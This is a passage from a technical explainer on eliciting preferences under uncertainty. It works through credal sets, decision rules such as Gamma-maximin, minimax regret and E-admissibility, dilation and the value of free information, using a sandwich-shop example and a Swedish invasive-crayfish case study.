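This assumes that the program multiplies the possibilities. If it takes the lowest one instead, repeating an answer has no effect. Weights that contradict one or more answers keep a possibility of 0.3, so the averaged regret of ham can never fall below 0.9. In Adam and Destercke's simulations, taking the lowest possibility also reduced regret more slowly than multiplying.

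The right amount of tolerance for wrong answers depends on how often people make mistakes and how much a bad recommendation would harm them. For an inexpensive purchase, the extra questions may be worse than an occasional bad recommendation. They are easier to justify for a medical decision.

### When the family of utility functions is wrong

Contradictions can also arise when every answer is right, because the program is searching the wrong family of utility functions. A weighted sum, for example, can't fully describe a person who cares most about an option's weakest point. Ordered weighted averaging can, because it attaches the weights to the lowest score, the next lowest and so on, instead of to particular criteria.

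Suppose a person's utility for a sandwich is 0.7 times the lower of its flavour and cheapness scores plus 0.3 times the higher. They value ham at 7, cheese at 6.2, fish at 5.2 and duck at 3. A weighted sum of the two scores with w₁ between 0.5 and 0.625 gives different utilities but ranks the sandwiches in the same order. The person could therefore compare every pair of sandwiches without revealing that the program assumes the wrong family of utility functions.

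This does no harm until the menu changes. After the questions "ham or duck?" and "cheese or ham?", a strict program has narrowed w₁ to between 0.5 and 0.7. The shop then adds the prawn sandwich from the previous section, which scores 9 for flavour and 5 for cheapness. Prawn is at least as good as every other sandwich at all the remaining weights, so the program recommends it with a max regret of zero. But this person values prawn at only 6.2, so they lose 0.8 points by not getting ham. They made no mistakes, and the program found no inconsistency.

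Adam and Destercke tested whether their measure of inconsistency could detect the wrong family of utility models. Their program assumed a weighted sum and a confidence level of 0.7, and the simulated people again answered at random 30% of the time. The program clearly detected the problem when people cared mainly about the lowest score, or when all their answers were random. It took longer when the ordered weights were random, because these utility functions are often close to a plain average, which a weighted sum can represent.

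The inconsistency measure also doesn't show whether the person's answers or the utility model is wrong. Repeating questions can help distinguish the two. If someone gives two different answers to the same question and doesn't consider the options equal, one answer must be a mistake. If they keep giving the same answers and these still contradict each other under the model, the problem is more likely to be the family of utility models.

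*Handling inconsistency caused by a inadequate preferential model choice in uncertain preferences* examines what happens when a program changes the family of utility models partway through the questions. Destercke suggests ordering families from simple to complex, each contained in the next, and moving to a larger one when the answers contradict the current one. The larger families could allow two criteria, then three, to reinforce or offset each other. He also suggests giving each assumption behind a model its own confidence level, so that a person's answers can count against that assumption. He describes both ideas as speculative.

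A larger family has more parameters to learn, so moving to one can take more questions. RIGA, the genetic algorithm described earlier, needed more questions when criteria could interact than for a weighted sum. The change may also be unnecessary. In the heart-transplant study, more flexible models predicted people's choices no better than a weighted sum. A program that treated every contradiction as a sign of the wrong family would ask more questions of people who had simply made a mistake.

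## Making decisions with a set of priors

Credal sets, the sets of priors introduced in the first section, are useful when people only partly agree about how likely different values are.

Suppose the sandwich shop has three kinds of customer. Flavour lovers have w₁ = 0.9, balanced buyers have w₁ = 0.6 and bargain hunters have w₁ = 0.2. One manager's prior for a new customer, P₁, assigns these groups probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another manager's prior, P₂, assigns them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

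| Sandwich | Flavour lover | Balanced buyer | Bargain hunter | Expected utility, P₁ | Expected utility, P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5.4 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 5.80 | 7.76 |
| Duck | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8.00 | 3.10 |
| Fish | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 7.20 | 5.24 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The first manager would recommend duck and the second cheese. As before, expected utility depends on a prior only through the average of w₁, which is 0.80 under P₁ and 0.31 under P₂.

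### Ways to build a credal set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each prior is the opinion of one member. The simplest credal set contains only the priors that somebody holds, here P₁ and P₂. Credal sets often also include every mixture λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Other methods start from one base prior and add the priors near it. The table shows three of these methods applied to P₁, with the mixtures of P₁ and P₂ for comparison.

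| Credal set | Which priors it contains | Average w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂ | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.2 | (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ, where Q is any prior on the three groups | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Density ratio, factor of 2 | Priors whose odds between any two groups are within a factor of 2 of those under P₁ | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Ball, radius 0.2 | Priors that can be reached from P₁ by moving at most 0.2 of the probability | 0.66 to 0.90 |

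In a contamination class, ε is how much of the base prior might be wrong. *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) informally describes it as the share of cases that follow some other distribution. When ε is 0.2, every group keeps at least 80% of its original probability. The ball has no such minimum, so it includes a prior under which every customer is a flavour lover.

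The general density-ratio class has a lower function L and an upper function H. A prior p belongs to it if, for some positive constant c,

L(u) ≤ c × p(u) ≤ H(u) for every utility function u.

In the table, L is P₁ and H is twice P₁. The odds of a flavour lover against a bargain hunter are 8 to 1 under P₁, so across the set of priors they range from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1. Walter points out that Bayes' rule turns a density-ratio class into another density-ratio class, but does not always turn a contamination class into another contamination class. Pericchi warns that choosing L and H can be very difficult.

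Bounds on particular probabilities are easier to ask people for. For instance, the managers might agree that between 10% and 80% of customers are flavour lovers. Pericchi calls this natural for elicitation, but notes that with many possible utility functions it allows very wild priors unless the analyst also restricts their shape. A narrower alternative is to vary the parameters of one standard family of distributions.

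The choice of method can determine the recommendation. Duck is the best sandwich under any prior that puts the average of w₁ above 0.7, and every prior in the density-ratio class does. In each of the other three sets, the best sandwich depends on the prior, so the program needs a further rule.

### Four decision rules

Statisticians often write Γ for the set of priors, and two of the rules take their names from it. In the definitions below, E_P[u(x)] is the expected utility of option x under prior P.

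- Γ-maximin picks the option with the highest value of min over P in Γ of E_P[u(x)].
- Γ-minimax regret picks the option with the lowest value of max over P in Γ and available y of (E_P[u(y)] − E_P[u(x)]).
- An option is E-admissible if at least one prior in Γ gives it the highest expected utility on the menu.
- An option is maximal if no single rival has a higher expected utility under every prior in Γ.

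Γ-maximin and Γ-minimax regret normally name one option, while E-admissibility and maximality produce a shortlist.

| Sandwich | Lowest expected utility | Largest shortfall | Maximal | E-admissible, P₁ and P₂ only | E-admissible, with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5.80 | 2.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duck | 3.10 | 4.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fish | 5.24 | 2.52 | Yes | No | No |
| Ham | 7.00 | 1.00 | Yes | No | Yes |

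Γ-maximin and Γ-minimax regret both pick ham. Ham's largest shortfall is 1.00, because the first manager expects 8.00 from duck and 7.00 from ham.

Neither manager thinks ham is best, so it is not E-admissible if the set contains only P₁ and P₂. It becomes E-admissible if the set also contains a mixture that gives P₁ a share between 39% and 80%, since the average weight is then between 0.5 and 0.7, where ham is best. Fish is never E-admissible, because no average weight makes it the best sandwich.

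Adding the mixtures changes only the E-admissible column. Under a mixture, one sandwich's advantage over another always lies between its advantages under P₁ and P₂, so the worst cases don't change.

### What each rule is for, and what counts against it

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). He thought a person could hold a set of priors without thinking unclearly. In a 1985 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that someone may refuse to name a probability after judging that a precise one "would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

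The rule suits groups because anyone who proposes an E-admissible option can point to a prior in the set under which that option maximizes expected utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues write in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Savage had already defended a forerunner of the rule for group decisions.

The rule's main drawback is that it can leave a long shortlist and doesn't rank the options on it. Duck stays on the list even though the second manager expects only 3.10 points from it. Levi therefore added tests, such as one for how secure each option is. If the program breaks the tie by comparing the options' lowest expected utilities, it picks ham when mixtures are allowed. When they aren't, ham isn't on the list, so the program picks cheese.

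Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* develops maximality, a rule that removes an option only if everyone on the committee would prefer the same replacement. The rule is cautious, but it can keep options that nobody should want. For example, fish is maximal because the first manager prefers it to ham and cheese, and the second prefers it to duck. But a lottery with a 30% chance of duck and a 70% chance of ham has an expected utility of 7.30 under P₁ and 5.83 under P₂, which is higher than that of fish in both cases.

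In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) uses a similar lottery to argue for E-admissibility over maximality. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option under every prior, because at least one prior makes that option best. Walley proved that the two rules agree if lotteries are available and the credal set includes its boundary and all mixtures of its priors. This is a reason to allow mixtures of priors in the sandwich example. No lottery between the other sandwiches beats ham under both P₁ and P₂, and some mixture of the two priors makes ham best.

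The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave Γ-maximin an axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They stated conditions on a person's preferences under which the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Apart from a trivial case, the preferences determine a unique closed, convex set of priors. Γ-maximin gives a definite answer, and each option's score doesn't depend on the other available options.

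But Γ-maximin can select an option that isn't best under any prior. Troffaes gives the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin ranks a certain 2.35 above five bets on the coin. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% gives an expected 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, so under any prior at least one of the two bets is better than the certain 2.35.

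Adding a constant to one utility function can also change what Γ-maximin recommends, as it can with maximin. If the shop adds 3 to every utility on the bargain hunters' scale, ham's lowest expected utility becomes 7.30 and fish's becomes 7.50. Γ-maximin then switches to fish, while Γ-minimax regret still recommends ham.

Γ-minimax regret is menu-dependent, like ordinary minimax regret, and it too can recommend an option that is best under no prior, as shown below. Hayashi's axioms for regret-averse choice cover a closely related rule. It measures regret against what the person would get if the program knew their exact utility function, rather than against the best single option under each prior. Under that rule, Ham's largest expected regret is 1.72, still the lowest of the four.

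Schervish and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all protect their users from a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Avoiding a Dutch book is a standard test of coherence, and since all three rules pass, it can't be used to choose between them.

The criteria do differ when a person plans several steps ahead. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) describes a problem adapted from Seidenfeld in which a person observes an event and then acts. Γ-maximin picks the same kind of action whichever way the event turns out. Before the event is observed, however, a plan to do something else after each result has a higher minimum expected utility. E-admissibility and maximality don't produce this conflict. It is a serious objection to using Γ-maximin in a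 program that chooses questions now and makes a recommendation later.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. With n options and a credal set defined by linear constraints, Γ-maximin takes n linear programs, one to find each option's lowest expected utility. Maximality takes up to n² − n, because it compares each option with every other. Kikuti and colleagues show that E-admissibility needs only n, one per option to check whether some prior in the set makes that option at least as good as all the others.

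A program can use more than one rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines two of the ideas in one model. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. A shop could similarly use E-admissibility to show its managers which sandwiches are still in dispute, then use Γ-maximin or Γ-minimax regret if it had to recommend one immediately.

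### How credal sets lead back to minimax regret

When the credal set contains a single prior, all four rules amount to maximising expected utility. When it contains every prior on the feasible set U, Γ-minimax regret becomes ordinary minimax regret.

As we saw earlier, the expected loss under a prior on U can't exceed the largest loss under any single utility function in U. For an option x and a rival y, the worst prior reaches this limit by putting all its probability on the utility function where y beats x by the most:

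max over all P on U of E_P[u(y) − u(x)] = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)] = PMR(x, y, U)

Taking the worst rival on each side gives max regret, MR(x, U). By the same reasoning, Γ-maximin becomes maximin utility.

For the three kinds of customer, the maximum regrets over U are 3.6 for cheese, 6.2 for duck, 3.4 for fish and 2.0 for ham. Ham's maximum regret occurs with the flavour lover, who values duck at 9. When the set contained only P₁, P₂ and their mixtures, ham's largest shortfall was half as large, at 1.0, because both managers think the customer might not be a flavour lover.

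The smaller number is a weaker guarantee, however, because it limits only the expected loss under the managers' priors. An individual flavour lover who gets ham still loses 2 points.

When utility is a weighted sum, each prior ranks the options exactly as a single utility function with the prior's average weights would. Γ-minimax regret over the mixtures of P₁ and P₂ is therefore the same calculation as minimax regret over every w₁ from 0.31 to 0.80. A program can reuse the linear programming methods described earlier, replacing the set of possible weights with the set of average weights.

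Contaminating P₁ by different amounts shows what happens between the extremes. The last row allows every prior on the three groups.

| ε | Average w₁ | Γ-maximin | Γ-minimax regret | Its largest shortfall | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 to 0.81 | Duck | Duck | 0 | Duck |
| 0.2 | 0.68 to 0.82 | Ham | Duck | 0.20 | Duck, ham |
| 0.4 | 0.56 to 0.84 | Ham | Fish | 1.04 | Duck, ham |
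| 1 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Ham | Ham | 2.00 | Cheese, duck, ham |

A narrower credal set makes the program's recommendations less cautious. If the managers accept that P₁ is at most 10% wrong, the program can recommend duck, because duck has the highest expected utility under every prior in the set. Γ-maximin stops recommending duck once ε exceeds one sixth, because duck's lowest expected utility then falls below 7. Γ-minimax regret keeps recommending duck until ε reaches one third, because choosing ham would also lose a lot if P₁ were right.

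At ε = 0.4, Γ-minimax regret recommends fish, a compromise that is never far behind the best sandwich but is never E-admissible. If the shop is willing to choose at random, an equal chance of duck or ham is better than fish under every prior in the set, and the largest shortfall of this mixture is 0.70. If the shop has to name one sandwich, it must decide whether it cares more about limiting the shortfall or about being able to cite a prior that supports its choice.

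### The invasive crayfish

*Robust Decision Analysis under Severe Uncertainty and Ambiguous Tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) applies sets of probabilities and utilities to a decision Swedish environmental managers faced in 2013. The marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning, had been found in Sweden in November 2012. The managers removed 12 animals, and a very cold winter followed. Trial fishing then found no more, but it could easily have missed some.

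The priors here concern the state of the world, while a separate set of utility functions represents the uncertainty about values. Sahlin and colleagues let the prior probability that crayfish were still present range from 0.1 to 0.9, and let the chance that trial fishing would detect them range from 0.1 to 0.5. Experts also gave a range for how likely each option was to eradicate them.

One expert scored each option from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on harm to other species, how long that harm would last, feasibility and cost. If eradication failed, the first two scores dropped to 1.

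| Option | Chance of eradication | Scores if successful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Kept |
| Catch the crayfish by fishing | 5–25% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Kept |
| Drain the water and remove them by hand | 30–50% | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Kept |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 40–70% | 3, 3, 2, 1 | Ruled out in a second analysis |
| Drain and use a biocide | 100% | 2, 2, 1, 2 | Ruled out |
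| Drain and raise the pH | 70–80% | 2, 1, 2, 3 | Ruled out |

Utility was a weighted sum of the four scores. To find the weights, the researchers asked the expert to compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, but didn't require an exact point of indifference. In one question, the guaranteed outcome was one point worse than a reference outcome on harm to other species. The gamble gave either the reference outcome or one that was two points worse on feasibility. The expert preferred the guaranteed outcome when the chance of the worse result was 60%, and the gamble when it was 35%.

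These two answers put the weight on harm to other species between 0.7 and 1.2 times the weight on feasibility. Two similar pairs of answers completed the set of weights, which had eight corners.

Sahlin and colleagues compared the options by interval dominance, a weaker test than maximality. It removes an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option. The test ruled out the biocide and the higher pH. Repeating it at each extreme combination of prior and detection probability also ruled out dredging.

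The exclusions of the biocide and of raising the pH do not depend on the probabilities. With the elicited weights, doing nothing has a utility of at least 1.96 even if the crayfish are certainly there, because it keeps its top scores for feasibility and cost. The biocide has a utility of at most 1.70, even though it always works, and raising the pH has at most 1.77. Someone who wants to challenge either exclusion would therefore have to dispute the scores or the weights rather than the probability that any crayfish survived.

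Interval dominance also failed to rule out doing nothing, even though fishing is better under every combination of probabilities and weights in the analysis. Fishing has the same scores as doing nothing and some chance of success. The test misses this because it compares the worst case for fishing with the best case for doing nothing, and those cases are based on different assumptions about the crayfish. Sahlin and colleagues chose interval dominance because the options themselves affect the probability that crayfish remain. They still concluded that fishing would have been better than doing nothing, but the managers did nothing. Nobody had found another marmorkrebs in Sweden by the time the study came out.

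The elicitation was the least tested part. Only one expert supplied the weights, and the researchers asked the minimum number of questions, so they had no extra answers to check for consistency. The expert still found it difficult to compare gambles after an explanation, and Sahlin and colleagues recommend having a facilitator present. They are also unsure whether the method would work in practice.

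### Simpler questions about the strength of preferences

Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, elicit preferences without using gambles. They learn how a person ranks the possible consequences and which exchanges between consequences matter more to that person. For example, someone might prefer duck to ham and ham to cheese, and care more about getting duck instead of ham than about getting ham instead of cheese. If these are the only consequences, and duck has utility 1 and cheese has utility 0, ham's utility must be below 0.5.

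Either kind of information may be incomplete. The program keeps every utility function that is consistent with the available information, and can combine the set of these functions with a credal set over the states of the world.

Asking about exchanges directly would take too long. For ten consequences, Jansen and colleagues count 45 questions for the ranking and 4,950 for the exchanges. One of their procedures uses only the ranking questions and measures how long each answer takes, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If someone takes two seconds to choose duck over ham and six to choose ham over cheese, the procedure treats the first preference as stronger.

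That assumption is convenient but can fail, since a person may also hesitate because a description is hard to read. The other procedure asks the person to label the strength of each preference as well. This takes more effort and gives only approximate comparisons, but it doesn't rely on response times.

Jansen and colleagues prove that each procedure recovers the person's true preferences if its assumptions hold. They also show that, under certain conditions, the program can find an optimal decision before it has learned all of those preferences. The program can use data from earlier users, if available, to choose which pairs to ask about first.

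## Learning and asking questions with a set of priors

When a customer answers a question, a program with a credal set has several priors to revise. The usual method revises each one separately.

### Updating every prior

The program applies Bayes' rule to every prior that gives the answer a positive probability and drops any prior that gives it zero probability. The updated priors become the new credal set. Bradley and Steele (2016) call this method generalised conditioning in *Can free evidence be bad?*

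Peter Walley's generalised Bayes rule reaches the same result through a single equation. Let L(u) be the probability of the answer from a person with utility function u. After the answer, the lowest expected utility of option x over the credal set Γ is the number μ for which

min over P in Γ of E_P[L(u) × (u(x) − μ)] = 0

For each prior, the quantity being minimised is the probability of the answer times the amount by which the updated expected utility of x exceeds μ. This amount is smallest, at zero, for the prior under which x has its lowest updated expected utility. The equation works as long as every prior gives the answer a positive probability.

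The two sandwich-shop managers from the previous section have priors P₁ and P₂. P₁ gives flavour lovers, balanced buyers and bargain hunters probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while P₂ gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose both managers accept that customers answer wrongly 10% of the time, independently on each question. The program asks "cheese or duck?" and then "ham or duck?", and the customer says "duck" both times. Only flavour lovers prefer duck in either comparison, so each answer multiplies the odds of a flavour lover against either of the other groups by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

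| "Duck" answers | Average w₁, P₁ | Average w₁, P₂ | Best under P₁ | Best under P₂ | Γ-minimax regret picks | Its largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.31 | Duck | Cheese | Ham | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | Duck | Ham | Duck | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Duck | Duck | Duck | 0 |

If the set also contains every mixture of P₁ and P₂, the program still needs to update only those two, because updating a mixture gives a mixture of the updated priors. The new mixture puts more weight than before on the prior of whichever manager thought the answer more likely.

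The managers come to agree because they start with different odds but multiply them by the same numbers. The same happens with any set of priors that all give the person's true utility function at least some minimum probability δ. The initial odds against the truth are then at most (1 − δ)/δ under any prior. If the questions can distinguish the true utility function from its rivals, enough answers will overcome those odds under every prior at once.

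In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe the idea that priors "wash out" in this way as a pillar of Bayesian philosophy. They also report a reply from the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and his coauthors that the short run is often of more interest. That reply applies well to elicitation, where a person may answer only a few questions.

### Why a set of every prior never learns

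The priors do not come to agree if the credal set contains every possible prior. One of these assigns probability one to the customer being a bargain hunter and zero to the customer being a flavour lover. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by some number, so it stays zero. Even if the customer chose duck a hundred times, every choice would count as a mistake under this prior. The average weight therefore still ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across the set, as it did at the start. This failure to learn is called inertia.

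Removing the priors that are completely certain doesn't help if the set still has others arbitrarily close to them. Suppose a prior gives flavour lovers one chance in a million and bargain hunters the rest. After seven "duck" answers, a flavour lover becomes more likely than a bargain hunter. Under another prior, which gives flavour lovers one chance in a billion, it takes ten answers. For any number of answers, the set contains a prior under which it takes more.

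A feasible set of utility functions avoids inertia only because the program treats the answers as infallible. As we saw, minimax regret over U is Γ-minimax regret over every prior on U. If customers never make mistakes, a bargain hunter can't answer "duck". That answer then has probability zero under the prior that puts all its probability on a bargain hunter, so the program drops that prior and keeps every prior on a smaller U. If customers made even one mistake in a million answers, no answer would have probability zero under any prior, so the program would drop none of them and the max regret would never fall.

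For this reason, the error-tolerant methods described earlier need a rule for handling utility functions that contradict the answers. Adam and Destercke use confidence levels to discount these functions, and Escamocher and colleagues discard the ones that imply too many mistakes.

### Near-ignorance priors

Some credal sets express almost no prior information but still allow learning from data. The best known of these near-ignorance priors is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* (Cattaneo, 2013) describes it as apparently by far the most studied and used imprecise probability model.

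Suppose each observation is either a success or a failure, such as a customer ordering duck or something else for lunch. The model contains a family of priors for θ, the long-run rate of success. Each is a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown rate, with mean t and strength s. The strength works like a number of imaginary earlier observations. All the priors share the same s, while t can be any number between 0 and 1. Before any data, the probability of a success can therefore be anything between 0 and 1. After k successes in n trials, it lies between

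k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

so the range has a width of s/(n + s), which shrinks as the data accumulate.

Somebody still has to choose s, and Cattaneo shows how much that choice can matter. In his example, six of the first seven trials succeed, and a person must bet for or against success on the next one. At the odds offered, betting on success is better if the probability of success is above 0.8.

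| s | Probability of success | Best bet under every prior | Γ-maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.82 to 0.86 | Success | Success |
| 1 | 0.75 to 0.88 | No agreement | Success |
| 2 | 0.67 to 0.89 | No agreement | Failure |

The most popular values of s are 1 and 2, and under Γ-maximin they lead to opposite bets. A single prior with a mean of one half also leads to opposite bets at these two strengths, giving success a probability of 0.81 at strength 1 and 0.78 at strength 2. Cattaneo concludes that using a set of priors doesn't in general make the decision less sensitive to arbitrary assumptions.

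That conclusion is strongest when the program has to name one option. The ranges for different values of s are nested, so under E-admissibility a larger s can add options to the shortlist but never removes any. A program that can report a shortlist therefore has some protection against a poor choice of s.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also relies on accurate observations. When t is close to 1, the prior puts nearly all its probability near θ = 1. With accurate records, a failure is impossible if θ is exactly 1, so one recorded failure changes even these priors. But if the café sometimes records the wrong order, a customer who always orders duck could have a failure on their record, so the priors closest to certainty hardly change. For any number of lunches, the set includes a prior so extreme that the records barely change it, and the range of probabilities remains 0 to 1.

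Cattaneo mentions restricting t to values between ε and 1 − ε, for some small positive ε. This excludes priors that are arbitrarily close to certainty. For a finite list of utility functions, the equivalent restriction is that every prior gives each function at least some minimum probability.

The credal sets from the previous section differ in this respect. Suppose the base prior is P₁, but the customer is a bargain hunter who twice chooses cheese over ham. Every prior in the contamination class with ε = 0.2 gives bargain hunters a probability of at least 0.08, and after the two answers cheese is the best recommendation under all of them. The ball of radius 0.2 includes the prior that gives flavour lovers a probability of 1, so cheese will never be the best recommendation under every prior in the ball, however often the customer chooses it.

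Cattaneo gives another example in which a tiny change to the credal set makes a large difference after an answer. Suppose an option is worth 1, 2 or 3 points to someone, and the set contains every prior under which its expected value is at least x. The person then reveals that the option isn't worth 2 points. The lowest expected value falls to 1 if x was 1.99, but stays at 2.01 if x was 2.01. This happens because the first set includes priors that put almost all the probability on 2 points and the rest on 1 point, while the second set doesn't. Cattaneo admits that the example is artificial, but it shows why such limits should be chosen carefully.

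### How an answer can widen disagreement

With P₁ and P₂, each answer brought the managers' average weights closer together. But priors that all give an event the same probability before an answer can give it different probabilities afterwards.

Suppose everyone accepts that a customer prefers duck to ham with probability 0.5. The program asks "ham or duck?", but the wording is confusing and some customers read the question in reverse. Nobody knows how often this happens, so each prior assigns misreading a different probability r, between 0.1 and 0.9, and treats it as independent of the customer's taste.

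If the reply is "duck", the customer prefers duck with probability 1 − r, the chance that they read the question correctly. If the reply is "ham", they prefer duck with probability r, the chance that they read it in reverse. In both cases, this probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Everyone agreed on 0.5 before the question, but they will disagree after either reply.

This effect is called dilation. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman established its basic properties in 1993. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) extends their work, showing that in certain robust Bayesian models, dilation also appears as data grows without limit.

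Repeating the question can make things worse in the duck example too. Suppose the customer may misread each repetition independently, with the same probability r, and replies "duck" twice. If r is 0.1, the probability that they prefer duck is now 0.988. If r is 0.9, it is 0.012. The second reply has widened the range again because, under each prior, it is further evidence for the same conclusion as the first.

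Dilation can occur even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half of all customers prefer duck and half like spicy food, but nobody knows how the two tastes are related. Among customers who prefer duck, the share who like spicy food could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A truthful answer to "do you like spicy food?" then has the same effect as the confusing question, widening the probability that a customer prefers duck from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Programs that infer preferences from loosely related questions can have this problem.

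In both cases, the priors disagree about whether the answer is evidence for duck or against it. If everyone knew that r was between 0.1 and 0.4, the reply "duck" would raise the probability of duck to between 0.6 and 0.9, and "ham" would lower it to between 0.1 and 0.4. Some disagreement would remain, but every prior would move in the same direction. Escamocher and colleagues assume that people answer wrongly less than half the time, which rules out the confusing question but not the spicy-food one.

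### Can free information be bad?

Dilation can lead a program to give up some utility to avoid a question. Suppose duck is worth 1 to a customer who prefers it and 0 to anyone else, while ham is worth 0.4 to everyone. Before the program asks the confusing question, duck has an expected utility of 0.5 under every prior, so Γ-maximin picks duck. After either reply, duck's lowest expected utility is 0.1, so Γ-maximin picks ham.

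A program that looks ahead can predict this. It expects 0.4 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid a free question.

Bradley and Steele describe the same problem with two urns. Each holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but you don't know how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so its expected value is 1. Once you learn which urn it is, the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Under Γ-maximin you would then refuse the bet, so you would pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

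With a single prior this can't happen. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Without the information, they must choose the one option with the highest average utility across the possible findings. With it, they can choose the best option for each finding, so their average utility is at least as high. The result holds only in expectation, so a particular finding can still be disappointing.

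"Free" also means that the information doesn't change the value of the outcomes. Bradley and Steele point out that this excludes a friend telling you how a novel ends.

Good's theorem still holds for each prior in the duck example. The table shows what the program can expect from each plan.

| Plan | Expected utility over the set |
|---|---|
| Take duck without asking | 0.5 |
| Ask, then take duck whatever the reply | 0.5 |
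| Ask, then take ham whatever the reply | 0.4 |
| Ask, then take the sandwich named in the reply | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| Ask, then take the other sandwich | 0.25 to 0.65 |

No prior favours always taking ham. Γ-maximin does so anyway because it uses a different prior after each reply, even though r can't have two values at once. The worst case is r = 0.9 after "duck" and r = 0.1 after "ham", and in both cases the reply becomes evidence against duck.

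Γ-minimax regret avoids the problem in this example. After either reply, duck's largest shortfall is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and ham's is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the program keeps recommending duck, and asking the question neither helps nor does harm.

But this isn't true in general. Suppose there is also a fish sandwich, worth 0.9 to everyone who doesn't prefer duck and 0 to everyone who does. Before the question, duck is still the best choice, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.45 for fish and 0.4 for ham. After either reply, the largest shortfalls are 0.71 for duck, 0.81 for fish and 0.50 for ham. Γ-minimax regret now switches to ham as well, so a program that used it would also give up as much as 0.1 in expected value to avoid the question.

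### Replies to the objection

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, a rational person may have a set of priors, and every plausible decision rule for such a set allows paying to avoid free evidence. They keep the set of priors and look for a rule that handles free evidence better. They also cite examples of paying to avoid evidence, taken from Kadane and colleagues (2008).

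Bradley and Steele prefer the most permissive rule, which rules out an option only if another option dominates it. In the duck example, this rule would allow either duck or ham after the reply. Asking could therefore lead to duck, with an expected utility of 0.5, so paying to avoid the question is not better under every prior. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule can do better on this point.

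But a program that has to recommend one sandwich must still choose from the shortlist, and if it uses Γ-maximin to choose, the original problem returns.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, accept that a person with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. In the duck example, a program that commits to duck in advance keeps its 0.5 whether it asks or not. A program with a fixed policy can do this more easily than a person. But the designer must know beforehand which answers to ignore, and asking is pointless if the program ignores too many of them.

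Bradley and Steele don't think it is promising to blame the updating rule instead, though another rule might prevent dilation. The duck example shows why. If r might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the reply could be evidence in either direction, and a rule that kept the probability at 0.5 would hide that.

People with a single prior can also be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information if they are unsure whether they will update by Bayes' rule. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes they are certain they will.

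In elicitation, the designer can often change the question. Suppose that customers who misread one question of this kind misread all of them. The program could first ask a control question with a known answer, such as whether the customer would rather have the best sandwich imaginable or the worst. The reply shows whether the customer reads questions in reverse. The program can then ask "ham or duck?" and infer the customer's preference from the answer, so it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 under every prior.

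A program that plans only one question ahead would not find this solution. The control question is worth nothing by itself, because the program would still recommend duck with an expected utility of 0.5. Under Γ-maximin, asking only "ham or duck?" is worth −0.1, but asking both questions is worth 0.2. Planning two questions ahead is therefore especially useful when the program is unsure what an answer means.

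### Choosing questions by worst-case information gain

The value of a question also depends on the prior, so a program with a credal set has to decide which prior's valuation to use. One approach is to ask the question that is most informative in the worst case.

The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to change the distribution:

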